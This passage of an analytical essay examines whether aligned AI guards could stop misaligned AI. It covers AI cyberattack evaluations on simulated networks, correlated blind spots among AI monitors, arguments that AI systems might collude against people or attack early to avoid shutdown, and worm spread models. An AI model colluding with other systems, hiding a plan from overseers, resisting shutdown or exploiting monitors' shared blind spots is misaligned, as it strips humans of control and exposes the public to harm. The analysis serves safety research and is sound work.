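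DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but successful tasks included proving that a flaw existed and assessing someone else's bug report, as well as fixing flaws. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws that at least one team patched (43 planted, 11 real). Seven rival teams duplicated a lot of each other's work, so a single system should cost less. Companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars just for reporting a flaw, so even $6,600 for finding and fixing one is not obviously expensive.

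The gap between finding and patching matters more than the price. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have tools as good as those of all seven teams in DARPA's final combined, and each independently finds 86% of the flaws. If the defender immediately patched every flaw it found, the attacker could use about 12% of them all. If the defender patched only 68% of all the flaws, the attacker could use about 27%. Even if both sides found exactly the same 54 flaws in the final, the attacker could still use the 11 that the defender found but failed to patch.

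Even a good patch protects nobody until people install it. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* reports that attackers exploit flaws in about 5 days on average, whereas organisations take a median of 35 days to fix critical flaws in web applications and an average of 252 days across all flaws. These figures mix medians with averages and cover different kinds of flaw, so they give only a rough idea of the gap. The same article puts the engineering work at 6 to 40 hours per flaw, which suggests that writing the patch is a small part of the delay. If AI removed all 40 hours, an organisation would save about a week of its 35 days, and attackers would still have more than three weeks to use the flaw. Publishing a patch can even make those weeks more dangerous, because attackers can study what it changes to find the flaw.

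AI could help with the rest of the delay, for example by testing patches automatically. But much of it comes from old equipment, from staff who cannot switch off a system during working hours, and from organisations that do not know which software they run. Barak writes in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that advances in finding flaws would be of little use without an existing way to send digitally signed patches to people's machines. Someone has to build that kind of infrastructure before the AI system that needs it arrives.

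Some defenders will not invest in defence at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies make that investment. A hospital still running software from ten years ago is at d = 0 for every flaw found since then, however well the best companies defend themselves. A misaligned AI system seeking computing power or money can attack the hospital instead, so the average level of defence is a poor guide to what it could gain.

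### What AI has done for attackers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks where a model has to complete many steps in the right order. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

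Neither network had security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access to them.

AISI then worked with the security company SpecterOps to build a harder range, "Zero Energy", which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted route for the attacker, and it has stronger access controls and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. A model starts without any login and has to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2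 Astra, succeeded in every run they were able to finish, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The result shows that strong access controls and automatic blocking are not enough on their own, though the test was easier than AISI intended. A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. AISI had also switched off an important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were not active. Most importantly for this report, the network still had no people or AI systems watching for intruders and responding to them.

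A responder could make a large difference, because even a fairly slow security team might notice something during a 15-hour run and disconnect the machine. Barak argues that detection favours the defender because an intruder has to escape notice every time, whereas someone trying to get past a lock has to succeed only once. If each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that someone acted on, the attacker's chance of finishing undetected would be 0.95³², or about 19%. This assumes that the alarms are independent and that the attacker can't learn to avoid them. A capable model might work out which actions trigger alarms, which is one reason AISI needs to test models against real responders before anyone can estimate the attacker's real chance.

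Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also stressed what the test left out, saying that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He advised organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and said that the tools they need already exist. The median for critical web flaws is 35 days, so following his advice would mean responding roughly a hundred times faster.

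Developers can give defenders some extra time by restricting access to their most capable models, but this lead may be short. In 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on cyber tasks. AISI reported in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed, but added that this might not be true for the latest jumps in capability, such as that of Mythos Preview. An organisation that takes 252 days (a little over eight months) to fix a flaw could easily use up the whole lead on one round of patches.

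Defenders can also use the same models. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used several of them to look for faulty settings in a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that allowed malicious users to impersonate others. This is better evidence about everyday defence than a competition with planted flaws, because the system was real and its owners had already tried to secure it. But AISI was skilled and motivated, and it could repair its own platform without asking anyone. Neither this trial nor DARPA's competition had a live attacker, and AISI's ranges had no live defender. None of them can therefore show how much computing power a defender needs to offset a given amount used by an attacker, which is the number Barak's argument depends on.

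### Fields where repair is harder

Defenders of software have an unusual advantage, because they can repair it by copying. A patch that works on one machine usually works on a million others and costs almost nothing to send to them. If an attack destroys a machine's data, the owner can often restore it from a back-up. By contrast, people who have died cannot be restored, and although scientists can design a vaccine quickly, they then have to test it, and manufacturers have to produce a dose for each person.

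Garfinkel and Dafoe's explanation of why spending eventually favours defence assumes that full protection at any one point stops the attack there, and that a defender with enough resources can fully protect every point. In software, a patch stops attacks through the flaw it fixes, and a thorough search finds every flaw that needs one. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but both conditions seem harder to meet there. A vaccine may protect only partly, and a new pathogen may get round it. Covering every point would mean protecting billions of people, some of whom will refuse. More spending may still eventually favour defence against pathogens, but the amount needed may be out of reach.

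A better AI system may not be enough for defence to keep up with attack. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave, which may still not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. Designing something that disrupts the body can be much easier than designing something that stops the disruption without causing other harm. The paper adds that the balance between attack and defence becomes especially important when a field nears a ceiling, where more computing power yields little improvement. The defender's model is then hardly better than the attacker's, so the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier.

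This is a problem for the claim that a majority of aligned systems will be enough. Having 99 times as much computing power helps if defenders can use it to find a cure faster, but not if everyone has to wait for the same clinical trial. Defenders also can't simply study attacks until they know how to stop them, because the same research may help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that one study found attack currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. A single study is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, but its finding agrees with the argument about repair.

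Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the opposite case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a widely read scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence secretly spreads biological weapons through the world's cities and then triggers them. He mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are today. If technology advances as fast as the scenario assumes, he argues, people will also have much better ways to clean the air, detect new viruses and strengthen their immune systems.

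Buterin's examples address part of the problem with vaccines. An air filter or a lamp that disinfects a room does not need to be designed for a particular pathogen, so it can start working before anyone has identified the attack. If enough buildings had them, defenders might come close to the complete coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument requires. But people would have to install them in a very large number of buildings before an attack that may never come, and they would do little against a pathogen that spreads through food or water. Buterin shows that a forecast should let defence improve along with attack, but not that people would build the defences in time, and the figures for software patches are a reason to doubt that they would.

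### Whether a single failure would be enough

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), doubts that good systems would usually manage to protect the world from bad ones. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he gives several reasons. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust good AGIs enough to let them do what is necessary, and the good AGIs may lack the resources to do it. Some threats may be impossible to deal with once a bad AGI exists, so defenders would have to stop people from creating one.

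Byrnes does not expect better cybersecurity, cooperation between countries or a more resilient society to solve these problems. The options he considers feasible are far more extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, or building a massive defence system. These have serious enough drawbacks that one would want strong evidence before choosing among them. The evidence from software doesn't support such pessimism in every field, since software defenders have good tools and mostly fail to use them fast enough. His pessimism is easier to defend in biology.

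Bad odds might deter some misaligned systems from attacking, but defenders cannot rely on deterrence alone. Barak notes that several large surprise attacks, from Pearl Harbor to 7 October 2023, did not advance the attackers' aims, and that better calculation might have stopped them from going ahead. He adds that it was often the defenders who needed better reasoning and better information. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons why a weaker AI might attack despite the odds. If it expects its developers to shut it down or replace it within months, it may prefer even a small chance of success to certain defeat. It might also be overconfident, or want something much smaller than control of the world. But systems that attack too early are easier to beat and give people a warning.

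The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises the worry about single failures in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If people could have made nuclear weapons at home from ordinary materials, he argues, somebody would have used them, and no government could have stopped everyone who wanted to. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it becomes much better at preventing people from using technology this way and at cooperating globally.

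Barak rejects Bostrom's hypothesis because he expects dominant aligned systems to find the black balls first. His example of a black ball is a cheaper way to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. He also thinks that Bostrom underestimated governments, which imposed harsh restrictions on their citizens within weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic does show that governments can move quickly once people are frightened, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because they acted after the virus had already spread around the world and would need to act on a black ball before anyone had been harmed.

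The commenter who told Barak that aligned systems would need a defence against every lethal technology was concerned with how many there are, because each is a separate way for defence to fail. The commenter mentioned nuclear and biological weapons, nanobots and mirror bacteria (bacteria built from mirror images of the usual molecules). Humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with several close calls. The commenter argued that optimists have not justified their belief that humanity would survive a whole series of such technologies.

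The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If there are ten such technologies and the defence against each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance that all ten hold, each defence would need to be about 99.5% reliable. With 20 technologies at 95% each, the chance that all the defences hold is about 36%.

These figures assume that the defences are independent, so that one failing makes the others no more or less likely to fail. That is unlikely if the same aligned systems and governments are responsible for all of them. The chance that all of them hold would be 95% if they always held or failed together, and 50% if no two ever failed together.

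A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose there is a 90% chance that aligned systems turn out to be very strong, so that each defence holds with 99.9% probability, and a 10% chance that they turn out to be weak, so that each holds with only 51% probability. Each individual defence still has a 95% chance of holding. But the chance that all ten hold is now about 89%, because nearly all the failures are concentrated in the cases where aligned systems are weak.

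This is close to what Barak has in mind, since he thinks overwhelming superiority would protect people against many dangers at once. It also shows that the commenter's argument works only if each technology carries its own risk that greater general strength would not remove. Biology may well carry such a risk, if finding a cure is harder than making a poison no matter how capable the defender is. Nobody knows whether most of the other technologies do, and the 95% figure is only an illustration.

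Barak replied that the commenter was assuming defence would take infinite resources. The commenter denied this and expected defence against the vast majority of dangerous technologies to take finite resources, though sometimes more than a civilisation could muster in the time it had. There may also be rare cases in which the harm cannot be remedied afterwards. The commenter's example was vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a change in the laws of physics spreads through space and destroys everything it reaches. The only defence would be to stop anyone from starting it, perhaps by mass surveillance. A majority of aligned systems could help with that, but only by watching people and machines that had not yet done anything wrong.

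## Whether the guarding systems would be independent and allowed to act

Defenders with plenty of computing power and good tools can still lose if their guarding systems all miss the same attack, side with the attacker, or wait for an order that comes too late. Shared blind spots are the easiest of these problems to quantify.

Suppose three AI systems watch the same network, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss 1 in 1,000 attacks (0.1³). But suppose 30% of each system's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a kind of attack that was absent from their training data. Then 3% of attacks get past every system for that reason, and each system misses another 7% for reasons of its own. Together, all three miss about 3 in 100 attacks (0.03 + 0.07³), thirty times as many as when their misses are independent.

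If each of n guards has a 10% chance of missing a harmful action, and a share c of the misses has a common cause, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.1c + (0.1 × (1 − c))ⁿ.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Three guards all miss | Ten guards all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | almost never |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 30% | 3% | 3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If three guards each miss 10% of the time and only 1% of those misses have a common cause, all three fail together about twice as often as independent guards would. If 30% of misses have a common cause, adding seven more guards of the same kind makes almost no difference. Replacing one of the original three with a guard that shares no cause of failure with the other two cuts the chance that all three fail from about 3% to (0.03 + 0.07²) × 0.1, or about 0.35%.

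### Why AI systems resemble one another

Carlsmith expected many systems to be misaligned at once because nobody may know how to align them. In his notes on Aschenbrenner's review, he also cites a broader argument by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who expects advanced AI systems to be much alike for economic reasons. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will buy or license a copy and fine-tune it, giving it a shorter round of extra training for a particular task. A government unwilling to depend on a foreign model may build its own, but failed training runs are so expensive that it has good reason to copy a method that has already worked. Developers also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which could pass faults from one to the next.

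Hubinger expects nearly all AI systems to be aligned, or misaligned, to about the same degree. If he is right, the guarding systems would either have little to do or be misaligned themselves, and Barak's scenario of a dominant aligned majority restraining a misaligned minority would be unlikely.

Competition between developers doesn't guarantee variety either. One reader of Hubinger's argument pointed out that rival air forces fly fairly similar fighter planes, because each side drops designs that prove inferior.

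Another critic expected AI systems to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, and thought alignment would depend a good deal on the fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. If the critic is right and fine-tuning can change a system's aims, someone could accidentally or deliberately make a copy of an aligned model misaligned. Aligned guards would then face a few misaligned copies among many aligned ones, which is the situation where they would work best.

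Carlsmith adds that the alignment tax could make failures coincide. If the only known alignment method works just on weaker systems or requires tight restrictions on use, all the trustworthy guards will be weaker or more restricted than the systems they have to stop.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often current models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

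When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Buying guards from different companies may help less than one would hope, because the most accurate models tend to share errors wherever they come from. On Helm, being from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Origin mattered more on the Hugging Face questions, where a shared company added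 nearly 7 points and a shared base architecture nearly 8, compared with 5 for accuracy. In one odd case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Errors in the answer key could account for some of this. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake, and the best models will do so most often. This would make accurate models' errors look more alike than they are. It probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since weak models also agree more often than chance would predict.

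The same paper also simulated a job market, which is a closer match to a group of guards. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked them independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so part of the agreement was correct. But an attack that looked harmless to one guard could get past 20 guards in the same way.

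Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which can be turned into a rate of joint failure. Take two guards that are each right 90% of the time. If they are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so they agree in 82%. Error consistency is the agreement above that level, divided by the most there could be:

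k = (observed agreement − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)

If k is 0.3, the two guards agree in 87.4% of cases, and both are wrong in 3.7% of cases instead of 1%. The researchers' own measure, CAPA, also accounts for the models' confidence and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For definite yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to raise an alarm, it gives the same result as error consistency.

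The researchers used CAPA to measure how much the mistakes of 130 models overlapped. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group, because companies often build one model from another, which could have distorted the result. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind people would use as guards.

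In a second experiment, nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own (an average correlation of 0.84). Accuracy explains part of this, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

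A copy or close relative of the suspected system is therefore a poor guard, even if it is entirely honest. It is also likely to be the cheapest one available. But developers have some commercial reason to keep a variety of models. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models differed more.

These results show a tendency, but they don't measure how often real guards would fail together, and the 30% in the opening example can't be derived from them. The judges were models from 2024, much weaker than those of 2026, and most of the measurements come from exam-style questions. The results also concern shared gaps in knowledge, and a guard with the same gaps as the attacker may still be trying to stop it.

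### Whether guards would side with the attacker

A guarding system might also detect an attack and not report it. Aschenbrenner doubts that many different systems would cooperate in this way. He argues that the United States and China would each build military AI to fight the other's and would have every incentive to make sure it did, so those systems could join forces only after an extreme failure.

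Carlsmith does not assume that the guarding systems would be independent and allowed to act. If many systems are misaligned, he expects a lot of deception, but he doesn't expect them to have coordinated it from the beginning. If progress is fairly slow and power is spread among many systems, he expects complicated bargaining between people and misaligned systems, which he finds more comforting than a single bloc of AI systems united against humans. He would also like people to reward a system that truthfully exposes another one, but he regards this too as a temporary fix at best.

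Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expects AI systems to collude once they are much smarter than people. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is hubris for humans to suppose they can make them do otherwise. The systems would not need similar aims. Each would only have to predict how the others reason and cooperate with those that would cooperate in return. People would be left out because they could not predict the systems well enough to take part.

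One critic answered that systems with unrelated aims are rivals for the same resources, so an alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to break it, and any of them might as easily ally with humans. Whether rivalry prevents a deal depends on how each system values the possible outcomes. Suppose each values winning control of the world at 1, seeing its rival win at −1, and people switching both systems off at 0. Tossing a coin for control is then worth 0 on average, no better than being switched off. But a system that only wants paperclips gets none whether it loses to a rival or to people, so it values winning at 1 and every other outcome at 0. For this system, the coin toss is worth 0.5 and being switched off is worth 0. Two such systems have a reason to act together against people first, even if they expect to fight each other afterwards.

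The AI systems would have just as much reason to make a deal with people who offered better odds than a coin toss, provided each side could trust the other. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on AI systems being able to trust one another more easily than people can trust them. Another commentator doubted this, because most of the proposed ways for AI systems to establish trust would help people too. If one system can inspect another and confirm what it intends, people might use the same method. If the systems send each other messages, people can read the messages or impersonate one of the systems. This objection is weaker if only a very capable mind can carry out the inspection.

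The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent collusion between AI systems by design. He made the argument in the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and returned to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argues that collusion tends to be harder when it requires more systems, and when their knowledge, situations and roles are more varied and more opposed.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
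|---|---|
| few systems are involved | many systems are involved |
| the plan works even if some refuse | the plan fails if anyone refuses |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | they have different histories and opposed aims |
| any system can communicate with any other | information flows through a few fixed channels |
| they decide repeatedly and can see what others did | they decide once and see little |
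| all of them know that these conditions hold | each knows little beyond its own task |

Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to want the conditions on the right anyway. To get good answers, a developer would naturally ask several different systems for proposals and ask others to criticize those proposals. A developer that wants stable results can use fixed models that keep no memory from one problem to the next.

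A plan to seize control is less likely to stay secret when more systems are involved, provided they decide independently whether to report it. Suppose twenty systems could seize control only if none of them reports the plan, and people have promised a reward to any that does. If one system expects each of the other nineteen to stay silent with 95% probability, independently, it gives the plan a 0.95¹⁹ chance of surviving, or about 38%. It should report the plan if the reward is worth more than 38% of what success is worth to it. With only one other system involved, the reward would have to be worth more than 95%. But if the others all reason in the same way, and so will either all report or all stay silent, the chance is 95% however many there are. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Drexler is about whether the systems' choices would be independent. Yudkowsky expects very capable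 systems to be able to predict one another's choices, and Drexler wants to prevent this by making them different enough and limiting what they know about one another's situation. The finding that models share more errors as they improve somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view, though it concerns wrong answers in exams, not decisions about loyalty.

One reader who accepted Drexler's case for large groups still thought that two unrestricted systems checking each other would almost certainly collude once they were capable enough. Drexler's conditions also suit systems that answer questions, which he mainly wrote about, better than systems that defend networks. A system that defends networks has to exchange information with other machines, watch what they do, and respond to the same opponent repeatedly, so it meets several of the conditions in the left-hand column. An attack also may not need every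 system to take part. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and it went ahead without the others.

Drexler's proposal avoids some of this difficulty by using the panel before there is an emergency. In simulations, some systems would search for ways to seize power by military means and others would look for ways to block them. People would then build the defences the systems found. If they built them in time, there would be less need for guarding systems that act on their own in a crisis.

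### Who gives the order

Even a sound and loyal guarding system needs authority to act. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that defensive AI that follows human intentions has to do what the people who control it want. It therefore cannot act until they decide it should, unless they have given it standing permission.

Even if someone builds a powerful, well-behaved AGI, Byrnes doubts that responsible people would be willing to use it forcefully enough. He adds that some of the measures that might work would be disastrous if carried out imperfectly. In an online debate, one participant imagined an owner who asks an AI how to prevent a catastrophe. The AI proposes a worldwide campaign of persuasion. The owner refuses, having seen films in which people agree to such proposals, so the AI offers something more modest that probably won't work, and the owner accepts. Another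 participant found this implausible, because anyone who wants to survive would prefer the plan with better odds. But that holds only if the owner believes the AI about the odds, and a misaligned system could make the same proposal and quote the same odds.

Aschenbrenner expects society's caution about new technology to make people give the order, but his examples support the opposite conclusion at least as well. When the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, it held back a remedy while the disease was still spreading. Officials that cautious might quickly shut down a suspicious AI, but they might just as quickly forbid a powerful new AI guard. Carlsmith replied that societies are not consistently cautious anyway, citing gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

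If waiting for people is too slow, they could instead build a guard that acts on its own judgement, like the friendly but uncorrectable AGIs among Byrnes's extreme options. But they would have to get its aims right the first time, because they could not change them later. A guard powerful enough to stop a misaligned AI would also be powerful enough to become a serious problem itself.

Barak takes the other side in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. He wants AI to follow detailed rules, interpret unclear ones as an ordinary reasonable person would, and consult higher moral principles only where the rules leave a gap. People should write the rules and decide when to break them. He argues this partly on grounds of trust, citing a June 2020 letter in which over a thousand American healthcare workers supported protests against racism while opposing protests against Covid-19 restrictions. Barak thinks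 the signers may have been right about the greater good but misused their professional standing, and he notes that public trust in doctors and hospitals fell substantially over the following years. An AI that overrode its instructions for the greater good could lose people's trust in the same way, and with it the permission to act that Byrnes already expects to be scarce.

Barak admits that his approach rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the system reported incoming American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Barak uses him as an example of someone who put conscience above the chain of command, and considers the loss of an AI equivalent worth accepting. But Petrov's case is also an argument for human delay, because the alarm came from a machine and an automatic response would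 have been catastrophic.

False alarms are a practical obstacle to standing permission even when the stakes are much lower. Suppose a guard checks a million computers a day, and a misaligned system has entered ten of them. If the guard catches nine of the ten and wrongly suspects one healthy computer in a thousand, it raises about 1,009 alarms, and more than 99% of them are false. Barak argues that a detector can be oversensitive, since a mistaken alarm wastes only the effort of investigating it. That holds as long as someone investigates before the guard acts. If the guard disconnects every suspicious computer at once, it cuts off about a thousand innocent users a day, some of them perhaps in hospitals. If people instead spend half an hour investigating each alarm, each day's alarms take about 500 hours of work.

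An organisation can reduce this problem by requiring approval for only some responses. It can let a guard cut off one of its own office computers for ten minutes without asking, because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, but require a person's approval before the guard erases anything. Such rules, written in advance, would fit Barak's approach and remove much of the delay inside the organisation's own network.

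Permission to guard one network gives an AI system no authority over anyone else's machines, which is where a misaligned system that copies itself would go next. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter another person's computer without authorisation, with no general exception for self-defence. The UK's Computer Misuse Act is similarly strict. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have let victims pursue intruders into other networks under certain conditions, but it did not pass. There is good reason for caution, because attackers usually work from computers that belong to other victims, so a guard that strikes back may damage a bystander's machine. Well-meant intrusions can also do harm, as the Welchia worm did in 2003.

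Governments can authorise defensive actions that private defenders cannot. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left hidden access points, called web shells, on servers around the world. Many owners did not remove them. The FBI got a court's permission to enter hundreds of privately owned servers in the United States and delete the web shells without asking the owners first. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, six weeks after Microsoft had made the flaws public. The FBI did not repair the flaws or look for other malicious software on the servers, and the court's order did not cover servers abroad.

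## How delay multiplies harm that spreads

How much harm the six-week delay before the FBI cleaned up hacked Exchange servers did depends on whether the break-ins were spreading. If the intruders held the same few hundred servers throughout, each week of delay did about as much harm as the week before. If the number of servers they held had doubled every day, more than 99% of the break-ins would have happened in the sixth week.

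### A model of delay

Suppose a harm starts at size H₀ and grows at a constant rate r, so that after t days it has reached H₀e^(rt). The size could be the number of computers that a misaligned system controls. After a response delay T, a correction starts to remove the harm at rate c. The harm is still growing at rate r, so it shrinks only if c is greater than r. If c is less than r, the harm keeps growing, but more slowly.

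To get the total harm, add up the size over time. One compromised computer for one day counts as one unit-day:

total harm = H₀(e^(rT) − 1)/r + H₀e^(rT)/(c − r)

The first term is the harm done before the correction starts, and the second is the harm done during the clean-up. The delay appears in the exponent of both.

If one computer is compromised at the start and the number doubles every day, r is about 0.69 a day, and 1,024 computers are compromised after ten days. If the correction then removes them at twice the rate of spread (c = 2r), their number halves every day, and the total harm is about 2,950 unit-days. The table shows the effect of changing the delay or the strength of the correction.

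| Delay | Strength of the correction | Total harm (unit-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.1 times the growth rate | 16,250 |
| 10 days | 2 times | 2,950 |
| 10 days | 4 times | 1,970 |
| 10 days | removes everything at once | 1,480 |
| 9 days | 2 times | 1,480 |
| 5 days | 2 times | 91 |

Doubling the strength of the correction cuts the harm by a third, while halving the delay cuts it by 97%. Starting one day earlier reduces the harm as much as making the day-ten correction infinitely strong. Strength matters much only when the correction is barely stronger than the growth, as in the first row.

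If harm doubles every day, an organisation halves it by detecting an intruder, giving the order or installing the patch a day sooner. But AI tools that write patches faster help little while installation still takes weeks.

If there is a point of no return at size K, the correction has to start before the harm gets there. The deadline is

ln(K/H₀)/r

If harm doubles every day and becomes irreversible once it has grown a millionfold, there are about 20 days to stop it. Raising that threshold a thousandfold, for example by building sturdier infrastructure, adds only ten more days. Slowing the spread so that harm doubles every two days instead adds 20.

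Harm grows exponentially in the model, but a harm that spreads eventually runs out of places to spread to, and some harms never grow exponentially. If a thief takes the same sum every day, halving the delay only halves the loss. The model also fails when removing the cause doesn't remove the harm, as with pollutants that stay in the air for decades. And it treats r and c as fixed, although an opponent that sees what defenders are doing can change its methods.

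### Code Red and Slammer

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help, are a good test of the model because researchers measured how fast they spread and how fast people responded. In June 2001 a security company disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. On 12 July a worm called Code Red began exploiting the flaw. It spread slowly because a mistake in its code made every copy try the same addresses in the same order.

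A week later a version without the mistake appeared. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), tracked its spread by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses, where nobody has a legitimate reason to connect. It infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, and 2,000 a minute at its peak. It differed from the program security researchers had already analyzed only in how it chose addresses. So the opponent adapted within a week with only a very small change.

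Code Red stopped spreading at midnight that day because its author had programmed it to switch on the 20th of each month to attacking the White House website, not because defenders had stopped it. Everyone then knew that it would start again on 1 August, and the news media covered this heavily. Yet between 24 and 31 July the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5% a day. The patched share rose sharply, from 32% to 64%, only after the worm returned. During the first outbreak, restarting a computer removed the worm, but the computer was often reinfected, and some machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

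A second worm, Slammer, spread much faster. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Their longer analysis, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. At that rate Code Red could double 39 times in a day, while owners were patching another 1.5% of machines. Growing a millionfold would take about 12 hours at Code Red's rate and under three minutes at Slammer's.

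Slammer spread quickly because it was small. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that a machine could send without waiting. Each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 packets a second. With about 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, an infected machine would take about 14 seconds to hit a new victim, which implies a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The measured time was 8.5 seconds. The researchers thought there were probably more vulnerable machines than they could count, which would narrow the gap.

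Moore and colleagues found that the Slammer worm infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards but too late to limit the spread. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because its packets were easy to recognise and it used a channel that few important services needed. The worm disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre even though it carried no code meant to do damage.

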